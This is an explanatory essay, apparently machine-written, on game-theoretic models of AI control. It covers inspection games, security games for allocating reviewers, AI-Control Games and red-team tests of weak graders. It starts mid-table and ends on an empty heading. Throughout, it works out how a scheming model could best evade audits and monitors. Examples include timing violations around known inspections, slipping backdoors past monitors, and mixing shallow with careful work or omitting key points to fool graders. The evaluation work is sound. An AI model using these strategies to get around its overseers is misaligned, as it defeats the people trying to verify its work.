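| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The inspector should randomise, but save the inspection for period 2 more than half the time. Using it in period 1 leaves period 2 unguarded, while holding it in reserve prevents a violation in period 2 without catching anyone.

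The violator should randomise as well, violating at once with probability 1/3. If both sides play this way, the violator succeeds 4/9 of the time, gets caught 1/9 of the time and otherwise complies.

### What the violator sees and what the inspector misses

The violator's gain of 1/3 comes entirely from seeing whether the inspector has already visited. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) compares this game with one in which the violator must plan both periods in advance. With the payoffs above, the inspector can then flip a fair coin to choose which period to inspect. A violation in either period has an even chance of success, so the violator gets 0 on average, no better than complying. This gives developers a reason to keep a model from finding out which of its outputs reviewers have checked.

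Avenhaus and Krieger also solve the game for an inspector who sometimes looks at a violation and misses it. If β is the probability of a miss, the violator's payoff with the numbers above is 1/(3 − 2β) when β is at most 1/2, and β when β is larger.

| Share of inspected violations that the inspector recognises | Violator gets |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33 |
| 75% | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.75 |

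The formula changes at 50% because an inspection that misses more than half of violations no longer deters anybody. A violator who knows the inspector is coming still expects to gain by breaking the rules. Saving the inspection for period 2 then has no advantage, and the inspector may as well flip a fair coin to decide when to inspect.

### What it means to commit first

The inspector commits first by announcing its probabilities and binding itself to them, but it keeps the outcome of each draw secret. A violator who knows that the inspector will come in period 1 with probability 1/3 still gets only 1/3 on average, while one who could see the draw in advance would get 1 every time.

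In a zero-sum game like this one, the announcement neither helps nor hurts the inspector. It helps when the two sides' interests aren't exactly opposed. For example, an arms inspector would usually prefer compliance to a caught violation, because a violation means that inspections have failed to deter it. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) calculates how much commitment is worth in games that aren't zero-sum.

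Suppose the inspector loses 1 from an undetected violation and 0.5 from a caught one, and the violator's payoffs are unchanged. If the inspector could not commit to a strategy in advance, it would be tempted to save its inspection whenever it expected compliance in period 1, and the violator would exploit that. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own strategy, the violator violates in period 1 with probability 2/3, and the inspector loses 2/3 on average.

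Now suppose that the inspector commits to inspecting in period 1 with probability 1/3, the same probability it would have used without committing. The violator is indifferent between acting at once and waiting, so the inspector can make waiting the better choice by inspecting very slightly more often. The violator then complies in period 1 and breaks the rules in period 2 only if the inspection has been used. The inspector never catches a violation, but its average loss falls from 2/3 to 1/3 because violations now happen only about a third of the time.

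Without commitment, tougher penalties can fail to reduce misbehaviour. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) models an AI system that solves problems and an auditor that decides whether to check its work. In equilibrium, a larger penalty for the solver makes the auditor check less often and leaves the rate of misbehaviour unchanged. Economists call this the paradox of penalties.

For example, suppose the solver gains 1 from an unaudited violation and loses F from an audited one. The solver is indifferent when the audit rate is 1/(1 + F), which is 50% if F is 1 and 10% if F is 9. Suppose the auditor loses 1 with each audit, but an audit prevents a loss of 20 from any violation. The auditor is indifferent when 5% of the work contains a violation, whatever F is. Its average loss is 1 per piece of work with either penalty. If it could commit to an audit rate just above 10% with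 F = 9, the solver would comply and the auditor would lose only about 0.1.

People don't follow the equilibrium exactly. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* cites laboratory experiments in which higher penalties reduced inspections, as the theory predicts, but offenders responded to the penalties more than it predicts.

Security researchers usually argue that a defender can commit to a strategy by building a reputation for it. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) explains that a defender who repeats the same random patrol for long enough becomes known for it, but this works only if the attacker watches before acting. A developer can commit more simply, by writing the probabilities into the software that runs the deployment. This doesn't guarantee that the model knows the probabilities, but control evaluators usually assume that it does.

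*Commitment versus Flexibility* reports that Avenhaus and colleagues ruled out the violator committing first, because nobody can credibly bind themselves to an illegal act. The paper itself studies enforcement games in which the offender moves first and the authority chooses its response after seeing the offence. That order would suit a model that misbehaved openly, but a scheming model tries to hide what it has done from the blue team.

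### One audit plan for one violation or many

Von Stengel's main result is directly relevant to both concentrated and diffuse harm. His game allows any number of periods and inspections, and the violator can break the rules up to k times until the inspector catches it. The inspector's best plan doesn't depend on k, so it is the same whether the violator needs a single violation or will commit as many as possible. The inspector also doesn't need to know how many violations it has already missed.

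If a catch ends the game but carries no further penalty, the inspector should choose its inspection periods at random, with every possible set of periods equally likely. With 20 inspections in 1,000 periods, von Stengel's formulas give the following results.

| What the violator is trying to do | Result against 20 random inspections in 1,000 periods |
|---|---|
| One violation | 98% chance of success |
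| Ten violations, worthless unless all ten succeed | 82% chance of success |
| As many violations as possible | 46.7 successes on average before the catch |

The first row is the 98% chance that a random 2% audit misses a single backdoor. The last row follows from the spacing of the 20 inspections, which divide the 980 uninspected periods into 21 gaps averaging 46.7 periods each. A violator who never stops goes undetected for exactly the first gap.

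If this result carried over to AI control, a developer could choose what to audit without knowing which kind of harm it faced. One obstacle is that von Stengel proves the plan is independent of k only if the penalty for getting caught is proportional to what that violation would have gained. A thief caught at the first of ten thefts would then face a very small penalty if only the tenth was worth much. A model that the developer shuts down after its first bad action also loses all its later opportunities, but the game already counts that loss because it ends when the model is caught. Any extra penalty would have to be proportional to the gain from the violation.

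The more serious obstacle is that von Stengel's inspector knows nothing about a period until inspecting it, whereas a blue team has suspicion scores to guide its reviews. False alarms also use up some of those reviews. Von Stengel leaves false alarms and missed violations to future extensions. Avenhaus and Krieger report a solution to the version of Dresher's game that includes both errors, but only for a single inspection. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) finds efficient audit policies for a related problem, but also leaves imperfect verification open.

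### Which work to guard

In a security game, a defender decides where to look, rather than when to look as the inspector does in Dresher's game. The defender commits to a random allocation of guards, and an attacker who has observed the probabilities then picks a target. Games in which one side commits and the other responds are called Stackelberg games, after the economist who introduced them. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes their use for police checkpoints at Los Angeles airport and for assigning air marshals to flights.

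Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose using security games to allocate scarce reviewers across AI work. They contrast coding, where errors may be common but minor, with medicine, where they may be rare but very harmful. Suppose one reviewer can cover only one field at a time. An unreviewed attack does 2 units of harm in coding and 8 in medicine, and review prevents all of the harm.

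If the reviewer covers medicine with probability c, an attack on medicine does an expected 8(1 − c) units of harm and an attack on coding does 2c. Setting these equal gives c = 0.8 and an expected harm of 1.6. Always covering medicine would allow 2 units of harm in coding, and splitting time equally would allow an expected 4 in medicine.

A developer concerned only with honest mistakes might assign the reviewer differently. If mistakes occur in 10% of coding tasks and 1% of medical ones, a review prevents an average of 0.2 units of harm in coding and 0.08 in medicine. The developer would put the reviewer on coding all the time, and an attacker could then do the full 8 units of harm in medicine. Kim and colleagues describe this as an open technical problem. They want reviewers to go where the worst outcomes could occur, which requires estimates of severity that average error rates don't provide.

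Security games usually assume that the attacker knows the defender's probabilities. Korzhyk and colleagues asked what a defender should do if it isn't sure the attacker knows them. They found that in a large class of games with a single attack, the best plan to commit to is also an equilibrium plan if the attacker has observed nothing, so the defender can use the same plan in either case. This result can fail when the attacker can hit several targets, and in their experiments with multiple attacks it failed in a relatively large number of games. A developer that expects many bad actions therefore has more reason to care what the model knows about the safeguards.

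### How an AI-Control Game works

Griffin and colleagues combined these ideas with the two scores of a control evaluation in a model they call an AI-Control Game. They first posted it in 2024 and presented it in 2026 at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

The blue team moves first by committing to a plan for how it will respond to everything it might see during the deployment, and this plan can involve randomness. The red team learns the plan and chooses an attack strategy. The deployment then runs either in attack mode, where the untrusted model follows that strategy, or in honest mode, and the blue team can't see which.

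The two sides also differ in memory. The blue team's plan can depend on everything that has happened so far, so it could become stricter after a run of suspicious solutions, while the red team's strategy can depend only on what it sees at the moment. This fits a deployment in which each task goes to a fresh copy of the model with no memory of earlier tasks.

Each step of the game can produce a safety reward and a separate usefulness reward. If π is the blue team's plan and σ is the red team's strategy, the plan's two scores are:

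Safety(π) = minimum over σ of E[total safety reward | attack mode, π, σ]

Usefulness(π) = E[total usefulness reward | honest mode, π]

In equilibrium, the red team's strategy gives the lowest possible safety score against the blue team's plan. The blue team also has no other plan that, against the red team's best response to it, would improve either safety or usefulness without lowering the other. A game usually has many such equilibria, and their scores form the Pareto frontier. The theory doesn't determine which one to choose, because the developer decides how much usefulness to give up for safety.

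Calculating these scores doesn't require knowing a scheming model's goals. In an ordinary security game, the defender needs to know the attacker's payoffs, since an attacker who doesn't care about a target won't attack it. Griffin and colleagues' red team instead tries to make the safety score as low as it can. A real model with some other aim, such as keeping itself in use, can't lower the score further under the same plan, provided that the game allows the red team everything the model can do. However, the score doesn't account for deterrence. Even if the risk of getting caught would keep a model from ever attacking, the plan's safety score would be the same.

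The safety reward can represent either kind of harm. For concentrated harm, the game gives −1 at the first catastrophe and 0 for everything afterwards, so the expected total is minus the probability of a catastrophe. For diffuse harm, it gives −1 for every bad outcome, so the expected total is minus the expected number of bad outcomes. The reward can also vary with the severity of the outcome.

For example, suppose a model keeps attacking until the blue team catches it. If each attempt has a 0.3 chance of getting caught and a 0.2 chance of success, the probability of at least one success is 40%, as calculated earlier. If successes don't end the episode, the expected number is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. The safety score is therefore −0.4 under the first reward and −0.67 under the second, though the game is otherwise the same. With unlimited attempts, the two rewards would rank any set of such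 safeguards in the same order, because both depend only on the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of getting caught. The rankings can differ if one catch isn't conclusive or if the bad outcomes differ in size.

### Turning two scores into one game

Most methods for solving games need a single score. Griffin and colleagues therefore give safety a weight w between 0 and 1, give usefulness the weight 1 − w, and look for the plan with the highest weighted total. Repeating this with different weights traces out the frontier.

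For each weight w, the problem is equivalent to a zero-sum game that starts with a hidden coin flip. The coin selects attack mode with probability w and honest mode with probability 1 − w. The blue team gets the safety reward in attack mode and the usefulness reward in honest mode, and the red team gets the negative of that reward. Over many plays, the blue team's average reward is w × safety + (1 − w) × usefulness. The red team can affect only the first term, because the model ignores its strategy in honest mode. This equivalence lets researchers use existing methods for zero-sum games. The weight expresses how much the developer cares about safety relative to usefulness, and need not be an estimate of the chance that the model schemes.

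A small example illustrates both the weights and the advantage of random plans. Suppose there are two types of attack and two monitors. Monitor 1 catches every attack of type 1 and none of type 2, and monitor 2 does the reverse. The blue team can run only one. The usefulness score is 0.9 with monitor 1 and 0.7 with monitor 2, which raises more false alarms.

| Chance of running monitor 1 | Safety | Usefulness |
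|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.90 |

Either monitor used alone has a safety score of zero, because the red team uses the type of attack that it misses. Choosing between them with a fair coin flip raises the safety score to 0.5. The Pareto frontier runs from the 50% row to the 100% row. The best plan is the coin flip if w is above 1/6 and monitor 1 every time if w is below 1/6. At exactly 1/6, those two plans and every mixture between them tie for best.

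Random plans also remove a weakness of weighted scores. In the previous section, no weight could select plan C, but a random choice between plans A and B did better at the same average risk, so plan C is no longer on the frontier once the developer may randomise. In general, a random mixture of two plans is exactly as useful as their average and at least as safe, because the red team has to use one strategy against both. The frontier therefore never curves inward, and every plan on it scores highest under some weight.

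The argument requires a blue team that draws one plan at the start and remembers which one it drew. A blue team without memory can draw a new plan for each task, but it can't keep following the first one.

### Who has to move first

Korzhyk and colleagues note that in finite two-player zero-sum games, it makes no difference whether a player commits first or both move at once. That result assumes each player can choose any random mixture of its complete strategies. The red team in an AI-Control Game can't do this because it has no memory, so the order of play can change the outcome.

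For example, suppose an attack has two parts, which the red team submits in separate tasks. The attack works only if both parts are the same type, either 1 or 2. The blue team can block one type.

If the blue team moves first, its best plan is to block each type with probability 1/2. The red team can respond by always using type 1, and it succeeds half the time.

If the red team had to move first, always using type 1 would fail, because the blue team would block that type. The red team would have to randomise, and without memory it would have to do so separately for each part. With even odds, both parts are type 1 a quarter of the time, both are type 2 a quarter of the time, and otherwise they don't match. The blue team blocks one of the two types, so the attack succeeds a quarter of the time. A red team with memory could draw a type once and use it for both parts, and would succeed half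 the time whichever team moved first.

If the red team committed first, the evaluation would therefore report 75% safety for a deployment that is actually 50% safe. In a zero-sum game, the blue team can never get a better guarantee by moving first than by moving second, so letting it move first is the cautious assumption. It is also realistic, because a developer has to install its safeguards before it knows how the model will attack.

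### What the computed plans added

Griffin and colleagues applied the method to the coding deployment described earlier, with its 1,000 tasks and 2% human review. They computed a frontier and measured its distance from the plans that earlier researchers had designed by hand.

With the original monitor, the distance was only 0.0042. If all of that were lost safety, the probability of avoiding a catastrophe would be 0.42 percentage points lower. An evaluator would need about 54,000 trials to estimate a probability near 50% that precisely. For practical purposes, the plans people had designed were already on the frontier.

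With the hypothetical weaker monitor, the hand-made plans were at least 0.02 away, or about five times as far. Random plans also mattered mainly in this case. This is plausibly because the red team gains little from predicting the blue team's response when the monitor is good, but can exploit a fixed response more when the monitor separates backdoors from ordinary code poorly. A difference of two percentage points is small, but it could matter to a developer that runs many deployments. About 2,400 trials would be enough to measure a probability to that precision.

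When Griffin and colleagues dropped their assumption that human reviewers never miss a backdoor, safety fell almost in a straight line as reviewers missed more. The formula for repeated attempts gives a reason to expect that. Let q be the share of attempts that reach a human reviewer and s the share that get through without review. If reviewers miss a share β of the backdoors they see, they catch q(1 − β) of all attempts, and s + qβ get through. The two still add up to q + s, so:

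Safety = q(1 − β) / (q + s)

With q = 0.3 and s = 0.2, safety is 60% if reviewers miss nothing, 54% if they miss a tenth of backdoors and 30% if they miss half. Safety falls linearly with the miss rate in this simple version, which ignores the limited audit budget and keeps the blue team's plan fixed. The reviewers' error rate can easily matter more than the choice of plan. In this example, missing 1% of backdoors lowers safety by 0.6 percentage points, which is more than the gap between the hand-made plans and the frontier.

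A blue team may be able to do better than the computed frontier, because Griffin and colleagues computed only memoryless plans, which respond to what the blue team sees at the moment and ignore the history of the episode. The game allows the blue team to remember, but computing plans with full memory is much harder. Even if the blue team saw only "suspicious" or "not suspicious" at each task, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible histories by the end of the deployment, and a complete plan would need a response to every one. The hand-made plans could therefore be further from the true frontier than 0.0042.

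The suspicion scores also come from Redwood's 2023 experiment, and both the models that write code and the models that monitor it have changed a great deal since then. The small gap with the original monitor depends on how well it separated that experiment's backdoors from harmless code. If untrusted models have since improved at hiding backdoors faster than trusted monitors have at spotting them, the results with the weaker monitor are the better guide, and a developer would gain more from computing its plan.

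## A game for work that is hard to grade

Griffin and colleagues could calculate a safety score because a program can check whether a backdoor works. Evaluators can't check a research plan that way. To calculate the expected damage from bad plans, they would need to know how good each plan was and how good an honest model's plan would have been, but they have only opinions about both.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task "crisp" if experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right, as with a mathematical proof, and "fuzzy" if it has no such clear standard. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to grade, since people can recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to define one. The difficult ones are those where human judgement is systematically wrong, as when 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an aether.

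Research ideas seem hard to grade. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers spend an average of 103 hours each carrying out ideas written either by human experts or by an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a scale of 1 to 10, reviewers of the written ideas scored the AI's 0.8 points higher overall than the humans', but reviewers of the finished projects scored the AI's 0.6 points lower. An evaluator estimating what a laboratory would lose by switching to the AI's ideas would therefore have found a gain when judging the written ideas and a loss when judging the finished projects. With so few projects, the final difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant, but the AI's scores fell significantly more than the humans' did.

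The later scores are better informed but still imperfect, because they depend on how well somebody carried out the idea and on what four or five reviewers thought of a short paper. In the earlier study that supplied the ideas, reviewers agreed only 56.1% of the time, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), 25 human experts predicted which of two research ideas would perform better on a set of benchmarks. They were right 48.9% of the time, which is close to chance.

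### Testing the graders instead

Terekhov and colleagues build on a 2023 proposal by Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to test the oversight process, meaning everything the developer uses to judge the model's actions, including human reviewers and any AI help they get. Shlegeris and Greenblatt call the process "locally adequate" for a particular model and deployment if it can identify the model's harmful actions whenever the model knows they are harmful. A process that is adequate for one model may fail for a more capable one, so Shlegeris and Greenblatt want developers to run the test in every setting where they use the model.

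In this test, the red team tries to train a version of the model whose actions get good ratings from the oversight process even though the evaluators know the actions are bad. Such an action is called a "proxy failure" because it stands in for the harm that worries the developer. If the red team can't get good ratings for proxy failures, the developer has evidence that the oversight is adequate.

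The evaluators need a way to know that an action is bad when the overseers don't. They can check more thoroughly, for example by having an expert spend a day on work that the overseers graded in ten minutes. They can also replace the harm with something a program can check. If the worry is that a model could write code that secretly compromises a data centre, the red team can try to write code that deletes a particular file on a protected server. This is a good substitute only if a model could delete the file undetected exactly when it could do the real damage undetected.

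For forecasts, the evaluators can use a past event and hide the outcome from the overseers. For research, Bowkis and colleagues similarly suggest using problems that scientists solved after the model's training data ends. They also suggest having a non-expert oversee tasks that only an expert can grade easily, and using the expert's grade as the true answer.

Shlegeris and Greenblatt also describe a test that doesn't require knowing the true answer. The red team trains two copies of a model to give wildly inconsistent answers that the overseers rate highly. If the red team succeeds, at least one copy must be giving bad answers. If it fails, the oversight could still be pushing both copies towards the same wrong answer.

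Shlegeris and Greenblatt expected these methods to work better for egregiously bad actions than for answers that are less helpful than they could be. It is easy to check whether a file has disappeared, but showing that advice was mediocre requires knowing how good an honest model's advice would have been.

### How the game works

Terekhov, Gulcehre, Hebbar and Benton proposed a game for work that is hard to grade in June 2026. The blue team uses a weak trusted model to grade an untrusted model's work and would train the untrusted model on those grades. The red team looks for poor behaviour that the weak model grades highly. Nobody has the true scores, so the evaluators use a better-informed grader as a ground-truth proxy.

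The value of the game is:

V = max over b of [min over r of g(r)], where r must satisfy w(b, r) > w*(b) − ε

- b is the blue team's choice of instructions for the weak grader.
- r is the red team's choice of instructions for the untrusted model.
- g(r) is the average score that the ground-truth proxy gives the resulting work.
- w(b, r) is the average score that the weak grader gives the same work.
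- w*(b) is the highest average score that any instructions could get from that weak grader.
- ε is the slack, or how far below that maximum the untrusted model's average can stay.

The blue team picks a grader, and the red team then finds the worst work that this grader scores within ε of the maximum. The constraint represents training, which should eventually remove any behaviour that scores well below the maximum.

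Unlike an AI-Control Game, this game has no separate usefulness score, because the harm is doing the work badly. If an honest model's work would score 8.5, the damage per task is 8.5 − V.

Suppose the untrusted model can behave in three ways.

| Behaviour | Weak score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Careful work | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Shallow work | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| Useless work | 8.0 | 2.0 |

With a slack of 0.05, only careful work scores high enough, and the value of the game is 8.5. With a slack of 0.2, the red team can also choose shallow work, and the value falls to 5.0. With a slack of 1.5, it can choose useless work, and the value falls to 2.0. The model, the grader and the work are the same in each case. Changing only the slack, which nobody has measured, moves the safety figure from very good to very poor.

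These values assume the model behaves the same way on every task. But the constraint applies to average scores, so the model could do careful work on half its tasks and shallow work on the rest. Its weak score would then average 8.95 and its true score 6.75.

| Slack ε | Value, one behaviour throughout | Value, behaviours mixed across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.5 | 6.75 |
| 0.2 | 5.0 | 4.67 |
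| 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A slack of 0.05 looked safe only because the red team had to choose a single behaviour. Once it can mix behaviours, each additional 0.01 of slack lowers the true score by 0.35 points, until the model is doing shallow work all the time.

### A frontier in place of one slack

Terekhov and colleagues acknowledge that ε may be hard to choose in a principled way. They therefore have the red team raise the weak score and lower the proxy score at the same time, and plot the best combinations it finds. On this "subversion Pareto frontier", the red team can get a higher weak score only by accepting a higher proxy score. A reader who thinks a particular slack is right can look up the result for it.

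Shlegeris and Greenblatt had suggested tracing a similar curve by training the model on a weighted reward, α × (weak score) − (1 − α) × (true score). In the example, the model would do useless work if α were below about 0.77, shallow work if it were between about 0.77 and 0.97, and careful work if it were higher.

The blue team wants a frontier on which any large drop in the true score also causes a large drop in the weak score. But the frontiers of two graders can cross. Call the grader in the example grader A, and suppose grader B gives careful work 9.0, shallow work 8.6 and useless work 8.5. If the model can mix behaviours, the red team can push the true score down to these values:

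| Slack ε | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.75 | 7.85 |
| 0.2 | 4.67 | 5.90 |
| 0.7 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The frontier shows that grader B is better if training leaves little slack and worse if it leaves 0.7 points. The blue team still has to decide which grader to use.

Operations researchers have studied the same structure. *Near-optimal robust bilevel optimization* (Besançon, Anjos and Brotcorne, 2019) considers a leader who wants protection against any reply within a tolerance δ of the follower's best. It defines a radius, the largest tolerance at which the leader can still meet its requirements. A developer could report a similar figure for each grader. If it needs an average true score of at least 5, it can tolerate a slack of 0.1 with grader A and about 0.27 with grader B. It would then have to argue only that the real slack is smaller than the reported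 figure.

### How much slack does training leave?

Terekhov and colleagues describe ε as covering both imperfect training and uncertainty about the weak score. The uncertainty is easier to estimate. Suppose individual weak scores have a standard deviation of one point. With the error rates used earlier (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection), a developer would need about 1,240 graded answers of each kind to distinguish shallow work from careful work by their average scores, but only about 13 of each to distinguish useless work from careful work. A weak model can grade thousands of answers with little compute, so noise alone shouldn't require a large ε.

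Training is harder to predict because it may stop before it reaches the maximum, especially if the model engages in exploration hacking. Shlegeris and Greenblatt suggest comparing against the scores that normal training produces. The developer would find the worst behaviour whose rating falls within that normal range. If several honest training runs ended with weak scores between 8.8 and 9.0, the developer might assume a slack of 0.2. But this measures how much honest models vary, and a model resisting training might stay further below the maximum.

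The maximum is uncertain too. When Terekhov and colleagues searched only for the highest weak score, they got a result slightly below scores they had found in another search. An estimate of w* that is too low lets in behaviours that should have been excluded, which makes the safety figure too pessimistic. In the example, if the evaluators thought the maximum was 8.85, shallow work would pass even with a slack of zero.

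The effect of a slack also depends on the grader's scale. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that AI judges' ratings of research ideas cluster in the upper middle of the scale. If grader A's score differences shrank to a quarter of their size, shallow work would score only 0.025 points below careful work, and even a slack of 0.05 would allow shallow work on every task. This might not matter if training responded to relative differences in score, since the slack would then shrink as well.

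Even perfect training wouldn't help if good and bad work got the same grade. *Unexploitable search* gives the example of an AI adviser that makes only sound suggestions but systematically fails to mention things the researchers have overlooked. If this selective advice has a weak score of 9.0 and a true score of 3.0, the value of the game is at most 3.0, however small the slack is.

A commenter on the post objects that this tie shouldn't exist if the overseers could recognise the omission, because in a direct comparison they would prefer the answer that included the missing point. If the commenter is right, the tie remains only where the overseers wouldn't recognise the problem even after seeing both answers. The post proposes training the model to choose unpredictably among answers with equal grades. If the model chose careful work and selective advice equally often, its average true score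 would be 5.75, which is better than 3.0 but well below what an honest model would achieve.

### Errors in the ground-truth proxy

Terekhov and colleagues tested their game on experiment planning. They extracted research questions from machine-learning papers and had Claude Opus 4.6 propose ten experiments or theoretical results for each set. The ground-truth proxy, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had access to the original paper, but the weak grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, didn't. They used only papers made public after August 2025 so that neither Opus nor Haiku would have seen them in training.

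The red team misled the weak grader, and the researchers found one that was harder to mislead only with access to the ground-truth proxy, which a real blue team might not have.

Both results depend on the proxy's scores, and the proxy is a language model. Having the paper gives it an advantage, but the paper describes only one reasonable way to answer the questions, so Terekhov and colleagues had to instruct the proxy not to penalise proposals for taking a different approach. If it still penalised them, the red team could lower the proxy score with good but unconventional proposals, and the evaluation would overstate the harm.

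The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose the proxy also misses the omissions in selective advice and scores it 8.5 instead of 3.0. If careful work and selective advice were the only options, the evaluation would report a value of 8.5 regardless of the slack. Because the red team looks for low proxy scores, it would have no reason to choose selective advice, even though a scheming model that knew about the omissions would have a strong reason to do so.

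Graders that share training data are especially likely to miss the same things. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI systems that share weights, data or training methods may make correlated errors. In this experiment, Anthropic built both graders and the model they graded.

Random errors in the proxy matter less, but they can still bias the result because the red team selects for low scores. Suppose it tries 100 behaviours, each with a true score of 7.0, and the proxy's average for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The lowest of the 100 averages will be about 6.25. The evaluators can correct this by scoring the chosen behaviour again on new tasks. Terekhov and colleagues saw a similar effect when they traced the opposite frontier, the highest proxy score for each weak score. Several prompts made up that frontier on the search tasks, but on new tasks a single prompt was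 best on both scores.

Evaluators could also compare the proxy with human judgement. *QED-Nano* (2026) treats Gemini 3 Pro's grades for mathematical proofs as the ground truth, after finding that its grading method agreed with human judgement. This is reasonable because experts mostly agree about proofs. AI and human judgements agree much less about research ideas. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, no AI judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with scientists' ratings on any dimension. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.26 between one model's ranking of grant proposals and the experts' ranking.

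None of those judges had a finished paper to consult, so Sonnet 4.6 may well have done better. The low correlations also don't prove that the judges were wrong, since the scientists may have been wrong instead. But they affect how to read a drop in a proxy score. If a proxy had a correlation of 0.35 with the truth and both scores varied equally, a drop of 3.5 points in the proxy score would on average mean a drop of about 1.2 points in the true score. That estimate applies to ordinary proposals, and the relationship could be even weaker for proposals that a red team had selected because of their proxy scores.

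A better test would compare the proxy's judgments with what happened when somebody tried the ideas. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* did this with pairs of ideas and their benchmark results. Off-the-shelf models such as o3 did no better than chance. On the pairs that human experts also judged, a system that included a specially trained version of GPT-4.1 picked the better idea 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for the experts. A proxy trained on results may therefore be more accurate than general-purpose models and experts, though this system still got more than a third of those pairs wrong.

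In an artificial task, evaluators can know the true score exactly. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* uses a setting based on the party game Codenames, with simulated overseers whose flaws the researchers chose, so they could tell when an overseer was wrong without relying on another grader. But a score in a word game has a fixed meaning, while nobody knows how much research is lost when the average rating of a set of proposals falls from 8.5 to 5.0. If researchers use only the best proposal in each set, nine poor ones might do almost no harm.

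Carrying out the proposals would answer that question more directly, but it would take a lot of work. Suppose the true drop is 1.2 points and the scores of finished projects have a standard deviation of 1.5, close to that of the overall review scores in Si and colleagues' study. To detect the drop with the same error rates as before, evaluators would need about 20 projects based on honest proposals and 20 based on the red team's. At 103 hours each, the 40 projects would take about 4,100 hours, all to check one behaviour.

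## Whether the red team is as dangerous as the model

A safety score is a minimum over every strategy the red team could use, but a real red team measures only the strategies it tries. Suppose it tries three attacks on a deployment, with safety scores of 80%, 70% and 60%. The evaluators report 60%. They can call the deployment at least 60% safe against a scheming model only if two premises hold:

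1. At least one of the strategies the red team tried is as harmful as the one the model would use.
2. The red team drew out the model's full ability, so the model couldn't carry out the same strategy any better.

If both premises hold and the test matches the deployment, the worst result is a floor on safety, because the model won't do more harm than the red team did. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), which outlines a safety case for models that might manipulate people, similarly requires the red team's substitute for the real model to be at least as good at manipulation.

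### Without the first premise, the result is a ceiling

Let T be the set of strategies the red team tried and S the set of all the strategies available. Since S includes everything in T:

minimum safety over S ≤ minimum safety over T

If an untried fourth attack would leave the deployment only 30% safe, the true minimum is 30%. No untried attack can raise the minimum, so the three results show only that worst-case safety is at most 60%. Similarly, for diffuse harm, if the worst behaviour the red team found does 6,000 hours of damage, the worst possible behaviour does at least that much.

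A low score therefore shows that the safeguards are weak, even if the red team was clumsy, but a high score could mean either strong safeguards or a weak red team. Redwood Research guesses that when the measured risk is below 1%, the real risk is probably more like 5% to 20%, partly to allow for weak red teams.

### Noise makes the worst attack look worse

Sampling error biases the worst result in the other direction. Suppose the red team tries ten attacks, all of which leave the deployment exactly 60% safe, and runs each one 100 times. Each measured score has a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. The lowest of the ten scores will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations below 60%, or about 52.5%.

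| Attacks tried, all with true safety of 60% | Expected worst reading, 100 runs each | Expected worst reading, 1,000 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 52.5% | 57.6% |
| 100 | 47.7% | 56.1% |

Statisticians call this the winner's curse, because it usually comes up when somebody picks the best of several options. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) gives the example of choosing the machine-learning model that did best in a test, which biases the chosen model's measured performance upwards. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how a company can exploit this bias by privately testing many variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and publishing only the best one.

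The evaluators can correct this by measuring the worst attack again, as they can with random errors in a ground-truth proxy. In the example above, the attack's score on new runs averages 60%.

Fresh runs don't help if the evaluators chose the wrong attack. Suppose one of the ten attacks leaves the deployment 55% safe and the other nine leave it 60% safe. With 100 runs of each attack, the evaluators would pick the worst one only about a third of the time, and the score from fresh runs would average about 58%. To reduce this error, they could do more runs in the first round or retest several of the lowest-scoring attacks.

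Fresh runs also don't correct a faulty formula. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which the best-looking option achieves nothing, even though one set of data was used to choose it and another to estimate its value. The statistical model behind the estimate was wrong, so the new data led to the same overestimate. Control evaluators could make a similar mistake when they use results from single attacks to calculate the risk over a whole episode. The attack that looks worst may be one for which the formula overstates the harm, and evaluators would have to run complete episodes to find out.

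The two errors won't reliably cancel out. Suppose the red team missed an attack that would leave the deployment 40% safe. Its ten attacks give a worst reading of 52.5% at first and 60% after the fresh runs, so the correction moves the reported figure further from the truth. The correction is still worth making, because the size of the noise depends on the number of runs, not on how many attacks the red team missed. Evaluators who want a safety margin for missed attacks should add one explicitly.

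Control evaluations need to report how many tries each attack got. An attack that works 5% of the time will work at least once in ten independent tries about 40% of the time. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that success rates for one try and for the best of several estimate different quantities, so comparing them doesn't show which system is safer. The red team should get as many tries as the safeguards would allow the model.

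### Safeguards tuned to known attacks

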